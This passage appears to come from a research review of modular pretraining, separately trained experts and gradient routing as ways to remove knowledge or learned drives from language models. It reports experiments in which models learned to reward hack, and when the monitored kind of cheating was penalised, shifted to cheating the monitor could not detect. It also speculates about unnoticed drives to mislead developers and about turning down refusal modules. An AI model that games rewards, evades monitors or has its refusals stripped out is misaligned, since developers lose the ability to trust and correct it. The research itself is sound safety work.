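Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch on any combination for different users. To measure what remained after removing a module, they found how far through training a normal model reached the same loss on that module's subject. With complete labels, the modules, data filtering and LoRA adapters all worked about equally well. With only half the data labelled, the modules worked best. Removing one left the model as good at its subject as a normal model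 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering and for LoRA. Even complete removal would leave a percentage well above zero, since general language skill helps with any text.

Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters, and the separation persisted as the models got larger. They do not know whether it would survive instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to build a removable region early and still be able to remove it after later training.

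Training each expert separately gives the strongest guarantee about removing data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a public model with 7 billion parameters. Each owner of a private dataset trains one new expert on it beside a frozen copy of the public expert, with attention also frozen. A developer can then add or remove an expert together with its row of router weights. No other expert has seen the owner's data, so removal is exact and does not need absorption.

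Adding experts also seems to do little harm to existing ones. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of experts from four to eight, the coding score stayed at about 17 and the mathematics score fell from 50.7 to 48.5, although the two versions answered different numbers of questions. This is encouraging for the durability of learned behaviours, but it depends on freezing everything the experts share.

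A model can keep much of an ability after the expert trained on the relevant data is removed. Without the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. But the public model, whose training data excluded news articles, scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full set of experts. In mathematics the two scores were 8.2 and 48.5, so the added experts supplied most of the skill. A drive that general training already encourages would be more like news writing, and removing an expert would leave most of it in the model.

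Other designs offer similar control. EMO, by Wang and colleagues, produces usable subsets of experts without subject labels. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends the use of separately trained experts to post-training, when developers shape much of a model's behaviour.

### Removing a learned tendency to cheat

The closest test involving a drive concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor checks each attempt at a task. Attempts it flags as cheating update only the removable adapter, and all others update both. The monitor never changes the reward, so training gives the model no incentive to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

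Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat in three ways, only one of which the monitor could detect. When they penalised the detectable kind, the model learned to cheat in another way on about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, the model had two adapters and cheated on up to 38% of attempts while both were attached. After the researchers deleted one adapter, it cheated on 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before training, and solved roughly 16 percentage points more of the puzzles without cheating than it had before training. When they repeated the procedure without routing, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts after the deletion.

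This success is little evidence about absorption. The undetected kinds of cheating never emerged during training, probably because the detected kind already earned full reward, so there was almost nothing else to absorb. The undetected kinds did appear in some of the tests with a much smaller model, and deletion suppressed them too. However, the gradients in those tests did not separate clearly between the two adapters, whereas they had for Shilov and colleagues.

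Ward and colleagues suggest another explanation, which they call inoculation. If the removable adapter already makes the model likely to cheat, training on an undetected example of cheating changes the kept adapter little. The two-weight example works this way, since d reduces the remaining error but receives no larger share of each update than k. They use "absorption" only for cases in which the removable part receives a larger share.

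In a second experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of coding tasks, half of which contained cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating records were labelled. After deletion, the model cheated on none of 99 tasks when explicitly told to cheat, compared with about 30% for both the untrained model and a model trained only on honest examples. Deletion alone can't explain a rate below the untrained model's, because the frozen base model remained. The kept adapter must have learned to counteract the base model's tendency to cheat. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods had low rates and routing showed no clear advantage. Each result comes from a single training run.

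Whether the deleted adapter held a general tendency to cheat is less clear. On a different set of programming problems, the 8-billion-parameter model cheated on 40% of attempts with the adapter and 10% without it, mostly in a way it had never practised. But when the prompts were changed to look less like those used in training, the adapter raised cheating by no more than about 2 percentage points in four of five versions, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. The adapter therefore increased cheating mainly in settings that resembled training, and it also contained some useful skill.

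### Drives that nobody has identified

All the methods that target a behaviour need someone to recognise it in at least some examples. A tendency that nobody has noticed gets no region of its own. The training that produces it also updates the weights that are kept, so deleting other regions will probably not remove it. Absorption can extend a label to similar cases, but a model's tendency to mislead its developers might have little in common with the cheating that a monitor catches.

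Developers can also look for removable parts after training. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched three small language models for attention heads whose removal would improve performance on a task. They tested every head separately, kept the ten best, and tried all combinations of up to three. Removing the chosen heads raised accuracy on new questions in all 12 model-task pairs, usually by 1 to 6 percentage points. The largest gain was in arithmetic, from 70.4% to 83.5%.

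They also prove, for a simplified attention model, that training on two tasks that need opposite uses of the same feature can concentrate that feature in particular heads. Removing those heads helps one task and harms the other. Separable parts can therefore form without any labels, and a conflict between behaviours may be one cause. But the search for these parts compares scores, so it needs a test whose score changes with the behaviour. Such a test may be harder to find than the heads when a drive appears only in rare situations.

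Even a known drive may be hard to remove cleanly. Most of the evidence concerns knowledge with a recognisable vocabulary, whereas a drive can rely on general abilities such as planning and predicting how people will react. Cloud and colleagues point out that many different training objectives may reinforce the same behaviour, and removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same computation. The best achievable outcome might be to delete whatever activates the drive and leave the abilities it uses. Later training could then reconnect those abilities, perhaps with far less data than it takes to relearn biology.

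The same methods create a risk for behaviours that developers want to keep. Roland and colleagues found that they could gradually restore a removed subject by turning its module back up from zero to full strength. Someone could presumably turn down a module for refusals just as easily. Keeping the weights private would limit who could do this, but releasing them would give every user the same control. Spreading refusals across the network would make them harder to delete in this way, but would also expose them to more of the updates from unrelated training.
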